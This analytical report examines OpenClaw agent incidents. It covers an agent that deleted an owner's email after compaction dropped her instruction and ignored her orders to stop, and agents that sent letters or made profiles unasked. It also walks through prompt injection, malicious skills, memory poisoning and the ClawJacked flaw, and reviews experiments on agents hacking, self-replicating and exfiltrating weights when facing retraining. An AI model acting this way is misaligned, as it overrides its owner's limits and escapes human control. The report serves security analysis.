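Yue says her real inbox was so large that it "triggered compaction", and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, when a conversation gets close to this limit, the software replaces older messages with a summary and keeps recent ones in full. The complete conversation stays on disk, but the model no longer receives it. If the summary leaves out "don't action until I tell you to", the model carries on without that instruction.

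In the version current in November 2026, compaction starts when the conversation reaches

the smaller of 0.75 × W and W − R

where W is the size of the context window and R is a reserve, for example 20,000 tokens. For a window of 200,000 tokens, compaction therefore starts at 150,000. If an average email takes up 600 tokens, the agent gets there after about 250 emails. A test inbox of 40 emails would use 24,000 tokens and never trigger compaction at all. The email figures are only illustrative, but they fit what Yue reported. She had tried the same task on a small "toy" inbox for weeks without trouble and, as she put it, got overconfident.

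Her trial could not have revealed the problem, however often she repeated it, because the failure depended on length. Even for failures that can happen at any length, a few weeks of success prove little. After n runs without a failure, the highest failure rate still consistent with the record, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 runs that is about 14%. An assistant with a clean record over 20 inboxes could still ruin one in seven.

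Summaries also build on earlier summaries, so an omission tends to be permanent. If an instruction has an independent 98% chance of surviving each compaction, it has an 82% chance of surviving ten. A long-running assistant may go through ten compactions without its owner noticing any.

OpenClaw now has protections that would make Yue's accident less likely, although some may have been added after it. The software keeps a copy of the owner's current request in the summary, even after repeated compactions. It also reserves a quarter of the summariser's input for the owner's older messages. That input is limited to about 40,000 tokens, roughly a quarter of a 150,000-token conversation but only about 5% of a 750,000-token one.

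These protections have gaps. If the software can't fit everything into an adequate summary, it stores the best one it has and shows a warning. If the summariser runs out of time, the software may drop older messages without summarising them. The current request is better protected than a rule the owner set days earlier, such as "always ask before you delete anything". Before compacting, OpenClaw reminds the agent to save important notes to its memory files, but the agent has to recognise that the rule is important.

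Compaction may not be the whole explanation for Yue's case either. Losing the instruction to wait explains why the agent didn't wait, but not why it chose to delete the mail. Another user suggested that her files of standing instructions might have told the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all such lines she could find but might have missed something. The summary may also have kept the aim of tidying the inbox but lost the instruction to wait. The "keep list" is some evidence for this, since it suggests that the agent had already sorted some of the mail. Settling the question would require comparing the summary with the original conversation.

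The agent's apology is weaker evidence. It wrote that it had broken her instructions and was sorry, and added, "It won't happen again." By then her complaints were in its input, and models readily produce apologies in reply to complaints. The agent also saved a rule to its memory to show its plan and get approval before acting. The rule may help, but OpenClaw's security guide calls such instructions "soft guidance only" and says firm limits come from tool restrictions, approvals and sandboxing.

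### Why the stop messages did not work

The second failure probably happened because OpenClaw handled Yue's orders to stop as ordinary messages. Those orders were new, so lost instructions can't explain it. The software recognises certain phrases as commands to abort and acts on them without waiting for the model. Version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Yue's post, added several more, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", two of the messages she had sent (OpenClaw, 2026). The release notes don't mention her, but the match strongly suggests that neither phrase had worked before.

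Ordinary messages that arrive during a run wait by default until the run has finished, according to older documentation included in openskynet, a modified copy of OpenClaw. Yue's settings are not known, but if her installation used this default, the agent would have received her order to stop only after it had finished deleting.

The default has since changed. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue* page, a new message now goes to the agent during the run. This still isn't an emergency stop, because any tool already running finishes before the model receives the message and decides on its next step. If the tool is a single command that loops through an entire mailbox, the message may again arrive too late. A separate setting aborts the run when a message comes in.

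Even the new abort phrases work only when they are the whole message, so Yue's third message, "Stop don't do anything", might still go to the model as ordinary text. A panicking user is unlikely to remember the exact wording.

### Messages and profiles that nobody asked for

Other owners have found that their agents dealt with outsiders on their behalf. TechRadar reports that one user's agent wrote a legal rebuttal to his insurance company and sent it without being asked. The letter happened to work in his favour. If it had conceded a point or misstated a fact, he could have sent a correction, but the insurer would still have had the original.

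In February 2026, Jack Luo, a computer science student, discovered that his OpenClaw agent had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site, and was screening possible matches. He had set up the agent to explore what it could do and to connect to platforms made for agents. Luo said that he had not directed it to create the profile or screen matches, and that the profile did not represent him authentically. It is debatable whether the agent exceeded its instructions, because "explore" could include many actions. Luo could delete the profile, but other people might already have seen it and formed an impression of him.

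OpenClaw's involvement is only suspected in a third case. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the widely used charting program matplotlib, rejected a code change from an account whose work looked AI-generated. He later wrote a post titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Willison connects the account to OpenClaw because its profile had a row of crustacean emoji and the project's mascot is a lobster, which is thin evidence. If a person told the agent to attack Shambaugh, the case belongs under deliberate use rather than mistakes.

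Reports of deleted files often give even less detail. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents. Its entry *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026) mentions deleted hard-drive data, but not the owner, the date, the amount of data or whether anyone recovered the files. An AI system wrote the entry. One of the five articles listed under it is about robots and, by the monitor's own description, reports no harm. A second entry, *OpenClaw AI Agents Cause Data Loss and Operational Disruption Due to Malfunctions*, also mentions service outages after software updates, again without details of a case. These entries show that journalists have reported such losses, but they are too vague to show what went wrong.

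### Why deletion and sending are hard to undo

An agent that only drafts an email changes very little, because the owner can delete a bad draft before anyone else sees it.

An owner can sometimes reverse a deletion, depending on how the item was deleted and what copies exist. Most email services move deleted messages to a trash folder and keep them for a while. Files are often harder to recover when an agent deletes them than when a person does, because agents often use the command line, which usually skips the recycle bin. The owner then needs a backup. A nightly backup can miss nearly a day's work, and a synchronised folder may copy the deletion to the owner's other devices, although many such services keep deleted files for a limited time.

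A sent message is even harder to take back, because the recipient has a copy. Gmail lets a sender cancel a message for at most 30 seconds. After that, the recipient can read it, forward it or act on it. If the message exposes private information, the owner can change a password but can't make a medical record private again.

Speed makes these mistakes worse. The search command in Yue's screenshot fetched up to 20 emails at a time. If an agent trashed 20 emails every ten seconds, a rate assumed here for illustration, it would get through 360 in the three minutes between her first question and her last order to stop. A person deleting mail by hand would have been far slower and would probably have noticed the mistake sooner.

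An assistant that only suggests deletions and drafts replies avoids most of these harms, as long as it doesn't have permission to delete or send messages itself. Yue asked for this kind of assistant, but hers had permission to delete.

### The missing denominator

These cases don't show how often assistants on personal computers cause harm. Calculating a rate requires counting the uneventful runs as well as the harmful ones. Anthropic could do this for its hacking tests because it had records of all 141,006 runs. OpenClaw runs on its users' own computers, and there is no reliable count of how many people use it, let alone how many tasks they give it.

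The available figures are a poor guide to how many people use the project. By 2 March 2026 it had 247,000 stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but a star is only a bookmark, and people can star a program without using it or use it without starring it. Without a proper count of users, the same number of reports could mean very different rates of harm. If 50 owners a year reported a serious deletion, the rate would be one in a thousand with 50,000 users, but one in a hundred thousand with five million. If only one victim in a hundred reported the loss, both rates would be a hundred times higher.

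Publicity further distorts the picture of how common these mistakes are. Yue's accident became news largely because she was an alignment director at Meta and had lost control of her own agent. Someone less prominent who lost the same emails might have told nobody, and an owner whose agent deleted one important file might not know yet.

Counting the tasks an agent completes doesn't measure how often it causes harm either. An agent that gives up halfway through a form has failed, usually without harm, whereas Yue's agent did harm while making good progress on its task of clearing out an inbox.

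To measure a useful rate of mistakes, testers would have to run the same household tasks repeatedly and record every file deleted and every message sent. They would also have to name the model and the permissions, since OpenClaw works with many models and its owners set it up in very different ways. The tests would have to include long tasks, because short ones would not reveal the failure that Yue described, just as her toy inbox did not.

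## How outsiders take over someone else's agent

No outsider was involved in the deletion of Summer Yue's email, but some attackers try to take over agents by putting instructions in the emails and web pages that agents read. Attackers can also hide instructions in an add-on or connect directly to the software that runs the agent. A hijacked agent keeps its owner's permissions, so the attacker can use the owner's accounts without knowing the passwords.

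### Why a model can mistake a web page for an order

*OpenClaw security 101* (2026), a guide by the security firm Adversa AI, points out that a model receives its user's instructions and the pages it reads as one stream of tokens, or word fragments. Labels show where each part begins, and developers train their models to put a user's request ahead of a web page. The labels are only more text, though, and training makes the right response likely but doesn't guarantee it.

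Databases have a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and a badly built website runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis, cites a post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre titled "Prompt Injection Is Not SQL Injection (It May Be Worse)".

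A rule to ignore every order in a document wouldn't work well either, because people often want their agents to follow such orders. A colleague may email to ask for last month's figures, and an invoice is a request to pay. The model has to judge whose requests to follow, and an attacker can write text that makes it judge wrongly.

Suppose the manager of the dental clinic asks an agent to look up the opening hours of three glove suppliers, and a prankster has got at one of the suppliers' websites:

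1. The prankster adds a sentence to the page, addressed to any AI assistant that reads it, asking for a calendar entry about buying a cactus. He makes the sentence invisible to human visitors.
2. The agent opens the page to find the opening hours.
3. The scaffolding adds the page's text to the model's input, including the hidden sentence.
4. The model now has two requests in its input. Most of the time it ignores the one about the cactus, but this time it returns a tool call for the calendar.
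5. The scaffolding checks whether the agent may write to the calendar. It may, so the entry appears.
6. The agent reports the opening hours, and its answer doesn't mention the cactus.

The calendar service received an ordinary request from the manager's account and had no reason to refuse it. The fifth step would work the same way for an email or a payment if the agent had permission to send one.

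Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, uses "lethal trifecta" for the combination that lets an attacker steal data this way: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of sending information out. Adversa AI finds all three in OpenClaw. An agent that lacks one of them can still do harm, as the calendar entry shows, but stealing secrets through it is much harder. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) points out that OpenClaw also takes in untrusted text from several messaging channels and the web at once. An attacker therefore has many places to plant it.

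*OpenClaw Threat Intelligence Report* (Beardslee, 2026) describes a demonstration by Matvey Kukuy, chief executive of the software company Archestra AI. Kukuy used text planted in an email to get a private cryptocurrency key out of a computer running OpenClaw in under five minutes. Nobody lost any money in the demonstration.

### Skills written by attackers

An agent is more likely to follow a malicious skill than a planted sentence that competes with the user's request, because owners install skills to give the agent new instructions or tools. OpenClaw's owners can download skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. In early 2026, anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish there, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security firm Antiy. Antiy dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January alone, seven accounts published 386 malicious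 skills.

Most of these skills were designed to deceive the owner rather than the agent. Their documentation claimed that the skill needed another program, and owners who installed it got malware that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Antiy notes that the trick exploited no flaw in OpenClaw. The trick could also work on the agent, since Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes similar text that instructed the agent to do the installation.

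Koi (2026), another security firm, found a few skills that worked differently. One was disguised as a weather tool and sent the owner's keys for paid AI services to a stranger. Two others worked as advertised for users of a prediction market, but their code also gave an attacker control of the computer.

Koi made its count by having a researcher's OpenClaw agent examine every skill on ClawHub. The researcher, Oren Yomtov, then checked each finding. Antiy arrived at a much higher number, and *ClawdPwned*, a study for the 2026 edition of the machine-learning conference ICLR, at a much lower one:

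| Count | What it covered | Malicious skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Koi, start of February 2026 | All 2,857 skills then on ClawHub | 341 |
| Antiy, 5 February 2026 | ClawHub's historical repository, including skills already removed | 1,184 |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | More than 10,700 skills, after the marketplace had grown | 824 |
| *ClawdPwned*, 2026 | 2,556 public skills | 49 "likely malicious" |

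Between Koi's two counts, the share of malicious skills fell from 12% to about 8%, while their number more than doubled. Antiy's figure of 1,184 is a running total, and ClawHub had already removed most of those skills, so dividing it by the 3,498 skills that remained on the site would wrongly put the malicious share at a third.

The low figure in *ClawdPwned* is harder to explain. The researchers judged skills against a standard list of ten security risks in language-model software, and their threshold may have been stricter. They may also have collected their skills after ClawHub began removing the ones Koi had reported, which would have lowered the figure. Removing 341 skills from 2,857 leaves 2,516, close to the study's 2,556, but the marketplace was also growing, so this is only a guess.

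None of these counts measures an owner's chance of installing a malicious skill. Two accounts published 1,067 of Antiy's 1,184, and 335 of Koi's first 341 came from a single campaign that used nearly identical tactics throughout. An owner who picked skills at random would have run a high risk, but few people choose software that way.

The number of victims is also unknown. Antiy found that 60 malicious skills still on the site had 14,285 downloads in total, but download counts are easy to fake. According to Adversa AI, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a harmless skill in January and inflated its download count to more than 4,000. He also recorded installations in seven countries, so some people did install a stranger's skill.

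At least one theft from an OpenClaw owner has been confirmed. Beardslee reports that on 13 February 2026 Hudson Rock, a firm that tracks stolen data, detected malware that had copied someone's OpenClaw configuration files. The malware collected many kinds of files, and the thieves may not have been looking for OpenClaw. Beardslee does not link the theft to a skill.

ClawHub responded to the February reports by screening skills with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and a scanner of its own. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that the marketplace had not blocked between February and May. Two installed password-stealing programs on Macs, and a third delivered similar malware in a form that the scanners missed. After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts behind them. Only one team's findings are counted here, so the total that got through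 could be higher.

The remaining two skills show why such screening is difficult. One was presented as advice on banks and brokerages, but it directed the agent to recommend links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list of products after people had installed the skill. The other had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in a scheme that favoured the scheme's operator. A virus scanner looks mainly for harmful code, so it can miss an instruction to recommend a particular bank, which is written in ordinary language.

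### Control panels left open to the internet

An attacker who can reach an agent's controls doesn't need to plant text. OpenClaw has a control panel, a web page where the owner can chat with the agent and change its settings. According to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, only the owner's computer can open the panel by default, but Beardslee describes a default that left it open to everyone. Some owners put their panels on the public internet, which lets them reach the agent from elsewhere but also lets strangers find the panel.

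Estimates of how many did so range from 1,800 to more than 135,000. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 21,639 on 31 January 2026 by searching for web pages with the panel's title. Less than a week earlier there had been about 1,000, so scans taken a few days apart could give very different results.

The scans also counted different things. Censys searched for titles with the program's two earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot, and may have missed panels already named OpenClaw. The security firm Bitsight counted more than 30,000 installations over 13 days, according to Beardslee. That total includes installations that were online for only part of the period, whereas Censys reported the number on a single date.

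SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, published a rising count of OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses. *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* gives the firm's highest figure. Both figures are from February.

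The figure of 1,800 installations has the weakest support. It comes from the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks*, an incident summary written by an AI system. The summary says they all leaked sensitive data but doesn't explain how anyone established this.

The scans counted exposed installations, which a stranger can find, but did not measure how many were compromised, meaning that a stranger had entered them. Most of the panels that Censys found still required a token before a visitor could see or do anything. In late January, O'Reilly found hundreds of panels. Eight were completely open and gave access to private messages and credentials.

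SecurityScorecard observed 40,214 OpenClaw installations and called 63% of them vulnerable, meaning an attacker might be able to get in. It linked 549 of the 40,214 (1.4%) to earlier breaches, but these links don't show that intruders got in through OpenClaw, because the breaches may have involved something else at the same addresses.

### A website that reaches the agent through the browser

Keeping the panel off the internet didn't fully protect an owner either. On 26 February 2026, Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) described a flaw, later known as ClawJacked, that let a website take over an agent on a visitor's computer.

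The flaw was that OpenClaw's gateway applied weaker checks to connections from its own computer, on the assumption that only the owner's programs would make them. But web pages also run code in the owner's browser, on the same computer. A malicious page could therefore connect to the gateway and gain full control if the owner's password was easy to guess.

Oasis Security proved this with a test page that could give the agent orders, read its settings and logs, and list the devices connected to it. The agent could search private messages or run commands on those devices, so the firm considered the flaw equivalent to a takeover of the whole workstation. OpenClaw released a fix within 24 hours.

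It is doubtful that criminals ever used ClawJacked. OECD's *Critical OpenClaw AI Vulnerability Allows Malicious Websites to Hijack Local AI Agents* (2026), another AI-written summary, states that they did and mentions malware campaigns. Oasis Security reports only its own demonstration, which confirms that the takeover is possible, and The Hacker News (2026) describes what an attacker could have done. The OECD summary may have confused the flaw with the malicious skills, which did spread malware that month.

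The researcher Mav Levin had discovered a similar flaw, which attackers could exploit only if the owner clicked on a malicious link. OpenClaw fixed it on 30 January, but according to Beardslee, SecurityScorecard found that 78% of exposed installations were still running versions from before the January fixes.

A better language model would not have prevented either flaw. The attacker's orders arrived through the owner's usual channel, so even a model that ignored every planted sentence could reasonably have followed them.

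### Instructions that stay in the agent's memory

An attack can continue after the owner closes the malicious page, because an OpenClaw agent's saved notes carry over to later sessions. If planted text gets an agent to save a note, the model may later receive that note as one of its owner's preferences, with no sign of where it came from. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. In the clinic, a false note that the manager likes a weekly reminder about cacti could cause the agent to keep creating calendar entries long after the supplier had cleaned up its website.

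Beardslee describes a more serious version, demonstrated by Kelby Hughes, a researcher at the security firm Trail of Bits. A document with hidden instructions led an OpenClaw agent to rewrite the file that defines its character and standing orders. The agent also created a scheduled job that kept putting the attacker's instructions back, so correcting the file without removing the job would not have fixed the problem for long.

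In an example from *Taming OpenClaw*, planted instructions caused the agent to write a malicious weather skill and give it priority over others. According to Adversa AI, Palo Alto Networks has warned that an attacker could also split an instruction across several messages sent on different days. Each piece might look harmless until the agent combined them.

These are demonstrations and warnings, but *ClawdPwned* found one skill on ClawHub that filled an agent's memory with the skill author's content. Owners can inspect the memory because OpenClaw stores it in ordinary text files, but a false preference is hard to recognise among hundreds of real ones.

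### How often planted text succeeds

AI companies now publish success rates for prompt injection in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 includes such tests. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed one of them, a benchmark of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, with the security firm Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. The benchmark replaced an older one that Claude models had nearly mastered.

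Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

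With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. The gap between Anthropic's models and the others is large, but Anthropic helped design the test and published the results, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

OpenAI has since reported a big improvement on its own tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, puts the model's resistance to planted text at 99.79% per query, up from 96.23%, so the attacker's success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. The 3.77% matches the rate that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 0.21% and Opus 5's 0.2% don't show that the models are equally safe, because the two companies used different attacks.

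How easily an agent can be hijacked can depend as much on its setting as on its model. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical desktop, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. For OpenClaw, *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* cites an audit that found 57% robustness to prompt injection, though this result may differ with the owner's choice of model.

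Even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed, an attacker who keeps trying can have a high chance of at least one success. If the attempts are independent, a 1% chance per attempt grows to about 10% after 10 attempts, 39% after 50 and 63% after 100. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, the chance after 100 attempts would be about 18%.

Real attack attempts are not independent, and the measured chance that at least one succeeds usually grows more slowly than it would if they were. In late 2025, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%.

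The likely reason is that success rates vary widely between situations, which an average doesn't show. If a 1% rate means that one agent in a hundred always falls for the attack and the rest never do, 100 attempts on a randomly chosen agent still have only a 1% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds could therefore be anywhere from 1% to 63%. An attacker who learns from failed attempts could do better still.

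Whether attempts succeed independently matters less to someone who attacks many people at once. If he sends one email to 10,000 agents and each has a 0.2% chance of following it, he can expect about 20 successes even if the outcomes are linked. An ordinary malicious email would probably succeed less often, because researchers choose strong attacks for their benchmarks.

### What defences have achieved

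Much of the recent progress comes from training. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red, rewarded it for finding successful attacks and trained its models to resist them. The 18-fold fall from 3.77% to 0.21% was measured on tests that use the same attacker. A model may resist GPT-Red's attacks better than those of a person with different ideas, so tests by outsiders are important.

Companies also put safeguards around the model, such as filters that check incoming text. In tests of Claude Opus 4.8 on coding tasks, safeguards cut the success rate of single attack attempts from 7.03% to 2.09%, according to VentureBeat. For the earlier Opus 4.6 on a graphical desktop, they cut the success rate over 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. Simple filters are especially weak because an attacker can phrase the same request in many ways. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw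 for non-technical users* (2026) finds OpenClaw's keyword rules insufficient and proposes a filter that checks the text's meaning instead.

The most encouraging result comes from web browsing, where Anthropic's testers failed to hijack Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the share of vulnerable ones could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. But attackers will deliberately look for situations that the testers missed.

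Many specialists doubt that training and filters can ever fully prevent prompt injection. The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view, according to the blog SuperAlign, because current models can't reliably separate data from instructions. The falling success rates are consistent with these doubts, since they show only that developers can make successful attacks rare. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1% success rate for a determined attacker as a meaningful risk.

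A stricter approach is to assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and to limit what can happen next. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft has developed such a system, called FIDES. It uses information flow control, a technique in which software outside the model labels data by its source and tracks what that data influences. If a stranger's email has influenced a request to send money, the software can apply a fixed rule to block the request, however persuasive the email was.

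Such a rule would have kept the cactus out of the clinic's calendar, but it would also stop the agent from paying genuine invoices on its own. Those come from outside too, and the agent can't pay one without using the amount and account number in it. The clinic would have to approve each payment itself or tell the software in advance which suppliers to trust.

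## Whether agents could hold large numbers of computers

A hijacked agent usually gives an attacker control of one computer, while a botnet gives him remote control of thousands or millions of compromised computers at once. Criminals have built botnets with ordinary software for decades, mainly to send spam and flood websites with traffic. In September 2026, Dario Amodei warned that AI agents might soon be able to build a far larger botnet without anyone asking them to.

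### What the forecast claims

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, starts from the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei worries that in 6–12 months (March to September 2027) a swarm of agents with similar misalignment but greater abilities "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

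The forecast is hard to test because it concerns what such a swarm could do. If nothing happens by September 2027, Amodei may have been wrong about the agents' abilities, or companies may have trained and guarded them better. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, notes that Amodei gave few specifics. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security firm Expel, told her the idea was "far-fetched" and objected to predictions that skip the steps between a concept and reality.

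Those steps are roughly as follows. The agents would have to:

1. get into many different kinds of machine;
2. find enough computing power to run the models that direct them;
3. stay on the machines, or get back in, after owners restart and patch them;
4. coordinate with one another;
5. outlast the efforts of companies, internet providers and police to shut them down.

Agents could do serious damage without managing all five. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Such a supply-chain attack would not require holding the whole internet.

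### Breaking in

To test whether models can attack a whole network, the UK AI Security Institute simulated a company's network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. A model completed all 32 in 3 of 10 runs, and the result rose to 6 of 10 in later testing.

With only ten runs each time, the difference could be chance. If it is real, a small gain in reliability was enough to produce it. When every step has the same independent chance of success, that chance is

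s = P^(1/32)

where P is the chance of completing the whole attack. A P of 30% requires 96.3% reliability per step, and a P of 60% requires 98.4%.

The simulated network had no active defenders to notice the intruder and lock it out, and it was only one network. Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security firm iVerify, told Sabin that the internet runs on such varied networks and technologies that taking over all of it would be nearly impossible, and expensive.

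However, attackers can choose the weakest machines, and there are many. Schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years to patch their software, according to an Associated Press story carried by Gulf News. AI also helps people find new ways in. Sabin cites a worm (a program that copies itself between devices) that researchers at the security company Calif built with the help of AI models. It could take over WeChat accounts and spread to a victim's contacts without anyone clicking on a link. The researchers directed that work, so it is evidence about people using AI deliberately rather than agents acting alone.

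### Copying a model from one machine to the next

Agents that spread without a central server need to take a model with them. The Institute has also tested parts of this process, and success on its self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. It cautions that the tests are simplified and that real conditions would be harder. For example, its RepliBench benchmark separately scored skills such as obtaining computing resources and copying weights.

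Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, joined the steps together. They work at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, and they told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model onto it and start the copy running. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. Refusals are left out of these results:

| Model running the agent | Model it copied | Working copies |
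| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |

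The Claude and GPT models did not copy themselves. Their weights stay on their companies' servers, so the researchers gave them Qwen3.5-122B, a freely downloadable model, to install instead.

The rise from 6% to 81% in nine months came from later versions getting better at transferring the model and getting it running after they had taken control of the target, which is where Opus 4 usually failed. The rise is little evidence of better hacking, because the target was easy and Opus 4 already gained full control of it in all 36 of its runs.

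Some copies made copies of their own. In one trial, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. The researchers had set up all the servers and told each copy where to find the next server.

Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, who had earlier searched for exposed OpenClaw panels, comparing such test environments to "soft jelly". He thinks that sending 100 GB across a company's network after every break-in would attract attention. Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets had no intrusion detection and stored login details in places where real websites rarely keep them. They are less confident than O'Reilly that defenders would notice the transfers, since companies that work with AI routinely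 move large models around.

The researchers told the agents to spread, so these results don't show that agents tend to spread on their own. The Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. Air and colleagues cite experiments in which models tried to copy themselves under particular pressures. In one, Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate without those documents was 0.5%. A criminal who deliberately releases a worm doesn't need a model that tends to spread on its own.

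### The memory a large model needs

A model's weights have to fit in memory while it runs. The space they take up is

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

where the parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights. Developers can store each number in fewer bits to save space, at some cost in quality. For a model with one trillion parameters at 4 bits each, the result is 10^12 × 4 / 8 = 5 × 10^11 bytes, or about 500 GB. The text that the agent is working on needs additional memory.

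| Parameters | Weights at 4 bits each | Hardware that could hold them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 billion | 4.5 GB | An ordinary home computer |
| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | A home computer with a large graphics card |
| 122 billion | 61 GB | One 80 GB data-centre chip |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | At least seven such chips |

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so one trillion parameters is only a round figure. A model that size would still need far more memory than a home computer with 16 GB has.

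A botnet could in principle divide the model's weights among 63 home computers if each had 8 GB to spare. But a model writes one token at a time, and the computation for each token would have to pass through all 63 machines in turn. At 50 milliseconds per machine, a token would take about three seconds, and a step with 1,000 tokens of reasoning would take 53 minutes. An attack of a thousand such steps would last more than a month. The computation would also stall whenever a machine went offline, for example because someone closed a laptop. If each machine had a 99% chance of staying online for the next hour, the chance that all 63 would stay online is only 53%.

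These rough assumptions suggest that home machines could run small models or relay traffic to hide where an attack comes from, while the large model would need rented or stolen servers. CleverHans, the website of a machine-learning security research group, describes a worm with a similar design, though its model was small enough to run on a single data-centre chip. Copies of the worm on weak machines sent their queries to more powerful computers that it had already captured. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, which appears to describe the same research, notes that it took place in a laboratory cut off from the internet.

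Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports a success rate of about 37% for the full attack in a worm experiment. Clark finds this rate concerning. He suggests that people may one day have to release defensive agents that act like white blood cells on the internet.

### Small models on televisions and ovens

A month after its chief executive's forecast, Anthropic followed up with experiments on the smallest hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware. According to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*, they also ran a Google model with 26 billion parameters across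 15 TV boxes. At 4 bits per parameter, that model would occupy about 13 GB, or less than 1 GB per box.

Models with up to 30 billion parameters could carry out many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when stringing them together. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. For now, the models that fit easily on household devices aren't reliable enough to spread, and the ones that are reliable enough need better hardware.

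Zhou and Freeman expect that gap to close quickly. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2's current abilities by the end of 2026, and small self-replicating models may be possible soon after.

Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied computer worms since the early 2000s, told Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that agents will probably replicate one day, but that Anthropic had not convincingly demonstrated the new part. Its network was emulated, and the break-in was trivial. Bailey also doubts that "self-replicating" is the right term, because the devices shared one model. He expects a real AI botnet to put only a small coordinating program on each device, which would take instructions from elsewhere in the network.

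An agent may not need to copy a model to spread. *personality self replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes agents that spread by copying the text files that define them. For an agent such as OpenClaw, these files total about 50 KB, compared with 119 GB for the model weights in the Palisade experiments. The copy would still need a model to run on, probably through an account with a commercial provider, and the provider could close that account.

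### Computing power from outside

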